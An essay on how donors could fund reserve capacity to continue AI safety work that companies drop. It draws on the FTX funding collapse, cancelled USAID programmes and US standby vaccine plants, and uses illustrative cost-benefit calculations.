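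Smaller funders responded unevenly. Nonlinear, a small nonprofit, announced emergency funding two days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. But by 6 December, according to a post linked from *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, the EA Infrastructure Fund seemed to have stopped paying even grants it had approved.

Some people who replied to Karnofsky suggested cheaper ways to help. One proposed three-month exit grants, which would give people time to find other work without prolonging weak projects. Another suggested asking the Future Fund's former staff which grants they were most enthusiastic about, so that new funders could reuse their assessments. A funder taking over a company's programme could similarly consult the company's former research leads.

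### Choosing among cancelled aid programmes

The US government froze foreign aid in January 2025. By March it had decided to cancel 83% of programmes (about 5,200 contracts) at USAID, its main aid agency, according to the encyclopedia entry *United States Agency for International Development*. In late February, former USAID staff started Project Resource Optimization (PRO) to match cancelled programmes with private donors.

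The Center for Global Development's *Building the Future of Aid—Starting Now* explains how a team chose aid projects. The team began with public records of 22,700 projects worth $35.5 billion. They removed the sectors, countries and kinds of spending that were least likely to save lives or end extreme poverty cheaply, which left 2,000 projects. They narrowed these to about 600 using project descriptions, news coverage and interviews. They then asked the organizations running them whether they still needed money and what a "radically simplified" version would cost. The first published list had 55 projects and later grew to about 80.

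By the end of June, PRO had found donors for 22 projects and raised $25 million (Princeton SPIA, *After USAID Demolition, These Alumni Are Keeping Its Projects Alive*). On 24 September, it announced that every project in its first wave had funding for another 12 months, for a total of more than $110 million (*Center for Global Development's PRO Initiative Reaches Funding Milestone for about 80 Projects and $110M raised*, 2025). One anonymous gift had closed the last funding gap (Cheney, 2025, *How ex-USAID staffers turned crisis into action and mobilized $110M*).

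Only about 80 projects were saved, or 1.5% of the 5,200 cancelled contracts. The $110 million was 0.3% of the $35.5 billion that PRO started with, although that sum included projects the government hadn't cancelled. The dollar share also understates what survived, because donors paid for smaller versions of the projects. One nutrition programme in Nigeria went from $7 million a year to $1.5 million, according to Beaty's *These millennials working in finance and tech* (2025).

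Private donors did far better with one small part of USAID. According to Devex, they supported roughly 70% of the existing portfolio of Development Innovation Ventures, a unit that tested new aid projects. The unit's former leaders later founded an independent successor with around $45 million. DIV Fund's *Post-USAID Philanthropy Watch* (2026) reports that backing the successor was an easy decision for Coefficient Giving, which already knew the team.

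AI safety is closer to this second case. The movable part of a dropped programme might cost a few million dollars, and a handful of funders could know the people beforehand. PRO's average project received about $1.4 million, almost exactly the cost of the invented programme's first three months. But PRO could search public records, and it set aside awards whose descriptions were too vague, as the Center for Global Development notes. A company's internal projects usually have no public description, so a funder would depend on the research team's files.

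The speed of PRO's fundraising is less encouraging, since after four months it had raised less than a quarter of its eventual $110 million. Village Enterprise, which runs an antipoverty programme in Rwanda, used $1.3 million from PRO, $2 million from a special appeal, and an unrestricted $7 million gift it had received in 2023 to get through what its chief executive called seven months of uncertainty. Few local organizations had enough cash to do the same. An AI researcher with other job offers would be even less likely to wait that long for funding.

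Some donors also held back on principle. Dean Karlan, formerly USAID's chief economist, told Beaty that donors were right to be reluctant to clean up a mess if doing so creates moral hazard. An AI company may likewise find it easier to drop a programme if it expects a charity to continue it.

### When donors and companies run short together

The FTX collapse was worse because Open Philanthropy's available capital had also fallen over the previous year, partly due to a drop in Meta's share price. Open Philanthropy, the largest remaining funder, therefore raised its standards just as more organizations needed its help. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) describes a 50% decline in assets followed by a recovery.

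Future donors could depend even more on one industry. The Counterfactual values the OpenAI Foundation's shares at $180 billion, and *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that the Anthropic co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth could be worth $37.8 billion. The pledge names no recipients and isn't legally binding. If AI companies fell sharply in value, they might cut safety work to save money at the same time as the donors who could fund it elsewhere had much less to give.

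A promise backed by AI shares is worth less in an emergency than in an average year, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose AI shares crash in 10% of years, and a company cuts safety work in 40% of those years and in 10% of the others. It then cuts safety work in 13% of all years (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1), and 31% of the cuts (0.04 / 0.13) coincide with a crash. A planner who treated the two risks as unrelated would expect only 10%.

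The known cutbacks so far don't fit this pattern. OpenAI closed its safety teams while its revenue was growing quickly and donors with technology shares were getting richer. A crash is still worth insuring against, but it would be wrong to assume that most cutbacks will coincide with one.

The simplest protection is to turn some shares into cash early. A donor could sell $6 million of shares now, enough to fund the hypothetical programme for a year. If the shares then tripled, the donor would have $12 million less to give to charity than if they had waited. Employees of private companies may also have to wait until the company lets them sell. An endowment would last longer, and The Counterfactual suggests one for the whole field. At a 4% yearly payout, though, an endowment would need $150 million to provide $6 million a year.

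A mix of donors helps only if their money comes from different sources. Coefficient Giving's largest partner is Good Ventures, which Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz set up, and Tallinn invested in Anthropic. Founders Pledge made five grants in the first half of 2026, but its members are entrepreneurs, so their wealth may also fall when technology shares do. Each donor also takes staff time. An organization that spends two staff-weeks a year on each of five donors uses ten of one person's 44 working weeks, which comes to about $68,000 if the post costs $300,000 a year.

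Capping one funder's share of a budget to reduce dependence can make a shortage worse. Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. Suppose an organization caps Good Ventures' share at half and gets $2 million from others, so it can accept $2 million from Good Ventures. If the others cut their gifts to $1 million, it can accept only $1 million from Good Ventures, and its total budget falls from $4 million to $2 million. The organization should agree in advance to suspend the cap for a year in an emergency.

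Fixed commitments protected Open Philanthropy's grantees in 2022, but such commitments depend on the donor staying solvent. The news organization ProPublica had a multi-year grant from another Bankman-Fried foundation, which put the 2023 and 2024 instalments on hold after FTX collapsed. Paying the full amount into an account that a neutral charity controls would be safer. The donor could then no longer spend that money on something better, which is a serious drawback when the field changes this fast.

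### Donors with a stake in the companies

Several major donors have ties to the companies whose safety work they might pay others to take over. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and joined Anthropic in January 2025. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He is also the main funder of SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices and consistently ranks Anthropic first.

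*Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that Karnofsky's job has influenced Coefficient Giving's grants, but argues that nothing would prevent such influence. The essay's totals are unreliable. It claims that Coefficient Giving has distributed about $336 million across all causes since 2011, whereas Berger reports that it was distributing more than $750 million a year by 2023. But the argument doesn't depend on these totals, and the personal ties are public.

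SaferAI's funding hasn't stopped it from criticizing Anthropic, whose score it has lowered three times. People who understand the technical work often know each other, and a rule against all such ties would exclude many of the donors who care most. Coefficient Giving has also asked for more independent funders to correct its blind spots. But a few critical ratings don't show which projects a donor declined to fund, and a conflict of interest would be hardest to see in those decisions.

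Passing the money through another organization can help. For example, a government institute runs the UK AISI Alignment Project, although OpenAI contributes £5.6 million of its £27 million and Anthropic is also a backer. The arrangement also has to last. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* began with an outside administrator, the Meridian Institute, but the companies' own forum took over the fund after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. An agreement should therefore name a second independent administrator in case the first one closes.

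The most important rule for takeover money is that a donor with shares in a company shouldn't decide whether that company has pulled back from safety work. The donor can pay into the fund beforehand and let people without shares judge the evidence and choose the projects. The organization should also publish its donors' stakes and limit how much of a project's money comes from shareholders in the company the project examines. One-fifth is a reasonable starting limit, but it would make a project on Anthropic's models harder to fund than the same project on a competitor's.

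## Deciding how much spare capacity to pay for

A reserve of people, tools and chips costs money every year, even in years when no company drops any safety work. A funder has to decide whether the reserve is a better use of that money than more safety research today and, if so, how large it should be.

### A test for slack

Slack is worth paying for when

p × a × D × v > c × (1 − b)

- p is the chance, in a given year, that one of the companies the reserve covers pulls back from a safety programme.
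- a is the absorbed share.
- D is how many months sooner the work resumes because the reserve exists.
- v is the net value of one month of the whole programme, after subtracting the cost of running it.
- c is the yearly carrying cost.
- b is the share of c that the reserve recovers by doing useful ordinary work.

The left side is the expected yearly benefit. After a pullback, the reserve does a fraction a of the programme for D months when nobody would otherwise have worked on it. That is a × D programme-months of work, and multiplying by p gives the yearly average. The right side is the carrying cost minus the value of what the staff and chips produce before a pullback.

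All numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a company's 60-person safety programme costs $7.5 million a month, including computing. An outside reserve costs $10 million a year: $4.5 million for 15 posts, $1.1 million for evaluation tools, $3.1 million for 128 reserved chips, and the rest for managers, lawyers and exercises. Each year there is a 20% chance that the company pulls back. If it does, having the reserve ready saves nine months, and outsiders can continue 25% of the work without access (the absorbed share). The reserve then saves an expected 0.2 × 0.25 × 9 = 0.45 programme-months a year.

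If useful work recovers 70% of the carrying cost, the reserve costs a net $3 million a year, and v must exceed $3 million / 0.45, or $6.7 million. If the reserve sits idle, v must exceed $22.2 million.

Because v is what remains after running costs, a programme worth exactly what it costs has a v of zero. A month of the programme has to be worth $14.2 million in total, or 1.9 times its cost, to justify the busy reserve, and about four times its cost to justify the idle reserve. Subtracting the company's full cost is cautious, since the quarter of the programme that could move would cost about $0.5 million a month outside the company, compared with $1.9 million inside. But outsiders would have fewer chips and might get less done.

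### Which numbers matter most

The table changes one number at a time and leaves the others as they were, with b at 0.7 except in the last row.

| Number changed | Pessimistic value | v must exceed | Optimistic value | v must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 10% | $13.3 million | 40% | $3.3 million |
| D | 3 months | $20.0 million | 18 months | $3.3 million |
| b | 0 | $22.2 million | 0.9 | $2.2 million |

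The share recovered through ordinary work, b, makes the most difference in these ranges. It is also the only one of the three that an organization largely controls, and the organization can check it every quarter without waiting for an emergency.

The value of p is mostly a guess. Superalignment is the only confirmed closure of a large technical safety team since May 2024. One closure in about two and a half years is a rate of 0.4 a year, but a single case is statistically compatible with anything from one a century to two a year. Starting the count in the month of that closure also inflates the rate. If p were only 5%, v would have to exceed $26.7 million even for the busy reserve. A reserve that can take over work from any of five companies is more likely to be useful than one built around a single company's models, so tools and contracts should cover several companies where possible.

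Nine months is near the top of the likely range for D. A new organization needs four to nine months to produce a first useful result and a prepared one needs about one month, so preparation would usually save three to eight months. Nine is reasonable if the new organization also has to wait for a grant. If nobody would have picked up the work without preparation, D is the length of time the work would have stayed useful, which could be much longer.

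An organization can raise b by giving its spare staff work that they can drop at short notice, such as improving tools or reproducing other groups' results. Responding to smaller emergencies can also raise b. The organizers of ALERT, the reserve proposed in *Case for emergency response teams*, planned to activate it for some emergencies that don't threaten humanity's existence, partly to learn from them. A safety reserve could help investigate incidents at companies that haven't cut any safety work.

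Raising b has a limit, because people who are fully occupied may not be free when a company drops work. If the organization raises b to 0.9 and half the staff then turn out to be unavailable, the absorbed share falls to 12.5% and v must exceed $4.4 million. That is still below the original $6.7 million, so some loss of availability is worth accepting. But if b rises because the posts have become ordinary jobs, nobody is available and the reserve is worth nothing.

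### What a month of the programme is worth

Nobody has measured v for an AI safety programme. The company's spending on the programme is a poor guide to v, because a company counts the benefits to itself, and most of the benefit of preventing a disaster goes to other people.

Covid-19 vaccine capacity was worth far more to society than manufacturers were earning from it. *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) cites an estimate that having the capacity to make 1.5 billion courses a year three months earlier would have been worth $1.3 trillion to society.

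Their model is structured much like the test above. It multiplies the yearly chance of a pandemic by the loss it would cause and by the share of that loss that faster vaccination would prevent. They estimate the chance of a pandemic at least as severe as Covid-19 at about 1% a year. Even so, spending $60 billion up front and $5 billion a year on production capacity would gain more than $500 billion compared with waiting for a pandemic, because it would more than halve the time needed to vaccinate 70% of the world. A reserve can therefore be worthwhile even if p is far below 20%, provided the loss is big enough.

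A similar calculation for AI gives a sense of scale. Glennerster and colleagues cite a forecast that Covid-19 would reduce economic output by $13.8 trillion by 2024. If one month of the invented programme lowered the chance of an equally costly AI disaster by one in a million, that month would be worth $13.8 million, about what the busy reserve requires. The idle reserve would require a reduction of about two in a million.

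Nobody can distinguish a research programme that lowers the risk by one in a million from one that doesn't lower it at all. The pandemic estimates rest on records of hundreds of epidemics since 1600, and AI has no comparable history. So the test can't prove that a reserve is worth having, even though the required probabilities are so small that a reader who takes AI catastrophe seriously may think it is easily passed. The test is more useful for comparing a reserve with other ways of getting similar safety work done, because v then matters much less.

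### Whether a reserve invites cuts

A company may find it easier to drop a programme if it knows that outsiders will continue it. Dean Karlan made this point about aid donors. The problem could be bigger here because there are so few companies and they would all know about the reserve.

Suppose the reserve raises the yearly chance of a two-year gap in the programme by one percentage point. Outsiders would continue a quarter of the work, so the expected loss is 0.01 × 0.75 × 24 = 0.18 programme-months a year. This reduces the gain from 0.45 to 0.27, and v must exceed $11.1 million instead of $6.7 million for the reserve to be worth funding. An increase of 2.5 percentage points, or one extra pullback for every eight that would have happened anyway, would cancel the benefit, so the objection is serious even if the effect on each decision is small.

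No reply fully answers the objection that a reserve could lead companies to cut more safety work. Closing the programme saves the company $90 million a year whether or not an outside organization is ready to take over, so the reserve changes only how much criticism the company expects. Companies also make cuts without a reserve, as OpenAI did when it closed Superalignment with no outside organization ready to continue the work, but this doesn't show that a reserve wouldn't lead to more cuts.

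A company might also cut only the 15 movable jobs, knowing that outsiders could do them. Less research would then be lost than in the calculation above, because outsiders could continue most of what the company dropped. But donors would be paying about $6 million a year for work the company used to fund, which is a strange use of charity when the company has billions in revenue.

A reserve could also discourage cuts. The organization that runs it would log safety posts and testing periods, and a company that knows outsiders are watching may hesitate to drop work quietly. If this lowered the chance of a two-year gap by one percentage point, the reserve would gain the same 0.18 programme-months that it loses in the example. No good evidence shows which effect is larger.

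The organization can reduce the risk by how it behaves:

- It shouldn't promise in advance to continue any particular company's programme.
- When it takes over some work, it should publish what it can't continue, so that the company can't present the closure as a smooth handover.
- It should ask companies to agree now to pay for the first six months of any movable work they drop. At the company's own costs, this would be about $11 million for the invented programme.

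Companies will probably resist the last of these, but even a much smaller payment would make a cut less attractive. A fixed sum agreed years earlier also gives the company less influence over the outsiders than regular funding would. On balance, the objection is a good reason to keep the reserve modest and avoid advertising it as a replacement, but a weaker reason to have no reserve, because the documentation and access agreements would be useful even if no company ever cut its safety work.

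### Standby vaccine plants

The American government has tried paying for emergency capacity on a much larger scale. In the 2009 flu pandemic, it couldn't supply enough vaccine before the virus had spread through the population. So in 2012 the health department started the Centers for Innovation in Advanced Development and Manufacturing (CIADM) programme and signed contracts with three manufacturing sites. In a flu pandemic, the sites were supposed to supply at least 50 million finished doses within four months.

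*Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, concludes that none of the sites could make vaccines reliably enough to meet the programme's emergency goal. How the government spent the money explains much of this failure.

| Public spending | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Building and equipping the three sites, and training | 2012–2021 | About $400 million |
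| Production orders before Covid-19 | 2012–2020 | $33 million |
| Reserving capacity at two sites | 2020–2021 | Over $750 million |

Keeping a plant ready costs $30–60 million a year, according to officials GAO interviewed, but orders before the pandemic averaged about $4 million a year for the whole programme. In 2018 an internal review found that two of the three sites were using none of their available capacity and the third was using 7%. Officials avoided formally declaring sites ready for some services because the government would then have owed the sites fees it had no money to pay.

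The government had hoped private customers would keep the plants busy, but many stayed away, partly because they feared the government would push them out when it needed the space. A nonprofit that lends out reserved chips and can recall them within days might have the same trouble finding borrowers, so it should be cautious about counting on income from lending.

The worst failure was at Emergent BioSolutions' plant in Baltimore, which made ingredients for the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca Covid-19 vaccines. *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a staff report from the congressional Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, describes mould, poor cleaning, and temporary workers who mostly had little or no pharmaceutical experience. In March 2021 Emergent notified the health department that it had cross-contaminated the vaccines, and production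 stopped from April to July. By August 2022, wasted doses totalled more than 525 million, according to the subcommittee's *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022).

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still released more than 180 million doses from the plant, roughly a quarter of those whose fate is known. The amount the government paid for them is less clear. The congressional report puts payments to Emergent at $330 million before the government ended the contract, whereas GAO lists $506 million for the order that reserved the plant.

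Idleness was probably only one of the causes. One of Emergent's executives wrote in 2020 that he had been warning his colleagues about quality "for a few years". Shortly before an FDA visit, employees removed labels that marked batches with possible quality problems. Those are failures of management, and keeping a factory clean doesn't take years of practice. But regular production would have given the staff experience and exposed many of the problems earlier. Officials told GAO that it was difficult to assess a site's abilities when it wasn't making anything.

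The test for slack holds only if the reserve works when needed, so a funder should adjust it for the chance of failure. If the reserve has only a 50% chance of working, the expected gain halves and v must exceed $13.3 million, even with b at 0.7. A funder can improve those odds by paying for upkeep as well as equipment, and should have outsiders run the rehearsals, since the people in charge of a reserve have a reason to hide its faults.

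The third site, in Holly Springs, North Carolina, followed a different model. It received no production orders under the programme and left in 2018, but its owner uses the plant to make seasonal flu vaccine. Seqirus (2022), then the owner's name, said that the plant could deliver up to 150 million doses in a flu pandemic on top of its seasonal production. North Carolina Biotechnology Center's *CSL Seqirus to make bird flu vaccine in Holly Springs* reports that the company later won a $22 million federal contract to finish about 4.8 million doses of bird flu vaccine. CSL Seqirus (2025) also announced a contract that reserves 27 million pandemic doses for European countries. The buyers are paying for the right to call on a working manufacturer, which is very close to funding spare capacity in a working research organization.

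This model has limits too. The figure of 150 million doses is the company's own claim, and no flu pandemic has tested it. Public money also helped build the plant, through a contract worth about $487 million in 2009. But seasonal vaccine sales pay for the staff to practise every year, and the other two sites never had a similar arrangement.

The government has replaced CIADM with a consortium. ATI's *The Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing Preparedness Consortium* lists makers of raw materials, developers of manufacturing technology and firms that fill vials among the consortium's members. Officials hoped that large manufacturers would keep their workforce ready through commercial work, which would let the government pay less. Staff at one of the old CIADM sites warned GAO that without regular orders, the consortium would be an "on-paper" exercise. A list of AI safety reservists would have the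 same problem if they never rehearsed.

### Research, advocacy or legal duties

A funder could instead spend the same money on more outside research now. In the example, the busy reserve costs $6.7 million for each programme-month it gains, and the work itself costs another $7.5 million. Ordinary research would cost only the $7.5 million, assuming that outsiders work about as efficiently as the company, so the same money would buy about 1.9 times as much of it. The reserve is therefore the better choice only if the work it rescues is at least 1.9 times as valuable as what the funder would otherwise support.

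Work that a company drops could well be especially valuable, because nobody else may be studying the area and the people who understand it may be about to take other jobs. But companies also drop research because it has stopped producing results, so a funder shouldn't assume that the work is valuable. The project's file is the best evidence about which applies.

The tradeoff is less stark when the spare capacity is in a working organization. If b is 0.7, a $10 million grant buys $7 million of useful work now and $3 million of insurance. Many funders could get most of what they want from a reserve by expanding good research groups and attaching a few conditions about staff time and rehearsals.

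Advocacy could prevent some pullbacks. Publicity sometimes works quickly. OpenAI, for example, stopped threatening departing employees' equity after Vox exposed the practice. But publicity is probably less effective than this case suggests, because dropping a clause from an exit agreement costs a company much less than restoring a safety budget.

Binding duties on companies would take longer to win but would cover work that outsiders can't take over at all. Suppose a $3 million campaign has a 10% chance of securing a law that lowers the yearly chance of a pullback from 20% to 15% for five years. If each pullback it prevents would have stopped the whole programme for two years, the expected gain is

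0.1 × 0.05 × 24 × 5 = 0.6 programme-months

at $5 million each. That is a little better than the reserve's $6.7 million. But if the campaign had only a 5% chance of success, the figure would be $10 million, and nobody can estimate the odds of a new law that precisely. The comparison mainly shows that legal duties deserve serious money even when they are unlikely to pass, because they would protect all 60 jobs, including the 25 that have to stay inside the company.

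A legal right of access would also make a reserve more useful. It would raise the absorbed share from 25% to as much as 58%, and the expected gain from 0.45 to 1.05 programme-months a year. Outsiders would need 35 qualified people instead of 15 to reach those figures, so gaining the right without building capacity would achieve much less.

A separate organization should do the campaigning, since a company may be reluctant to open its systems to people lobbying against it. American private foundations generally can't pay for lobbying directly, so their realistic choice is between funding a reserve and funding more research.

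### Spending now or holding money back

A donor who waits until 2028 and gives ten times as much money can pay for chips and salaries, but can't make up for the lost time. New researchers need months or years before they can do useful work, and an organization needs a track record before a company will trust it. METR got broad access at Anthropic three and a half years after its first model evaluation report.

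Some people who work on AI safety think today's donors should spend quickly. They expect much larger donations later from AI companies' foundations and newly rich employees, who will probably give mostly to organizations that already exist. Early donors can therefore influence what later donors fund. If AI progress is very fast, money that arrives in 2028 or 2029 may also be too late to affect the most important decisions.

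The cost of waiting can be large. Let g be how much good a dollar does if a donor spends it a year later, as a fraction of the good it does today. A dollar held until the next pullback then does, on average, as much good as

p × g / (1 − (1 − p) × g)

dollars spent now, ignoring investment returns and counting each pullback at the end of its year. With p at 20% and g at 0.7, this is 32 cents, so the emergency would have to offer opportunities about three times as good as today's. If g is 0.9, it is 64 cents and the emergency would have to be only 1.6 times as good.

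Funders also have a reasonable case for waiting. *Case for emergency response teams* argues that the best realistic chance to influence some crises is while they are happening, when powerful people are making decisions and it is easier to see what would help. After a pullback, a funder knows which project needs money and which researchers are free. Someone who hires 15 people today has to guess which work will be dropped, and may hire interpretability researchers only to find that the next company drops its biology tests.

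Spare capacity may also become cheaper over time. Coding agents could reduce the number of people needed to take over a company's safety work, and chip prices may fall. Qualified people are already scarce, so spending more now could raise salaries more than it increases the number of researchers. But donors who keep their money in AI shares while they wait take a further risk, because those shares may lose value just when companies cut their safety work.

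The two arguments are mostly about different purchases. Managers who have worked together, access agreements, project files and tested tools all take a long time to build, so they are worth paying for now. Extra engineers and large numbers of chips can mostly wait until there is work for them, though a small block of chips is worth buying now if they keep selling out. The donor could also keep the money for the invented programme's first three months in cash. If a held dollar is worth only 32 cents, holding $1.5 million gives up about $1 million of good that the donor could have done today, which a large funder can tolerate but one with $2 million in total cannot.

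### Rules for three budgets

These rules limit spending on readiness to a fifth of a funder's yearly budget for technical AI safety. This limit is a judgement rather than a result of the test, but it leaves most of the money for research that will certainly happen.

| Yearly budget | Spend on readiness | What to buy |
|---|---|---|
| About $2 million | Up to $0.4 million | A log of pullbacks, four reproduction tests of project files, and legal templates |
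| About $10 million | $1.4 million | Three protected posts in a working organization, a share of common evaluation tools, and a yearly exercise |
| $50 million or more | Up to $10 million | The whole reserve in the example, spread over several organizations |

A small funder should pay for the log, the tests and legal work rather than for staff to wait on standby. Half a post for the log, 16 staff-weeks for the tests and $100,000 for lawyers cost about $360,000 in total, and every other funder can use the results. The small funder can also put a redirection clause in its ordinary grants, which lets grantees move staff to work that companies drop.

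A funder with around $10 million should pay for spare capacity only at organizations that already do good work. Five such funders, each paying for three posts, would cover the part of the hypothetical programme that can be transferred, if they agreed beforehand on who could call on the staff. They should rent chips only when they need them, unless test rentals have failed two quarters in a row.

A large funder can pay for the whole reserve and shouldn't wait for others to contribute. Each funder is tempted to let another pay, and Glennerster and colleagues find the same temptation among countries preparing for pandemics. In their model, though, the United States would still gain $61 billion by acting alone. Beyond about $10 million, a second reserve would mainly help if two companies pulled back at once or one dropped an unusually large programme. Additional money should go to ordinary research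 and, where the law allows, to campaigns for notice and access.

The funder should review a reserve of any size every year, using the latest figures. If ordinary work recovers less than half the carrying cost, v must exceed $11.1 million even if the other numbers stay the same, and the funder should shrink the reserve or give it more work. If the reserve fails two rehearsals in a row, the funder should treat the absorbed share as zero and move the staff to ordinary research until someone fixes the problem.
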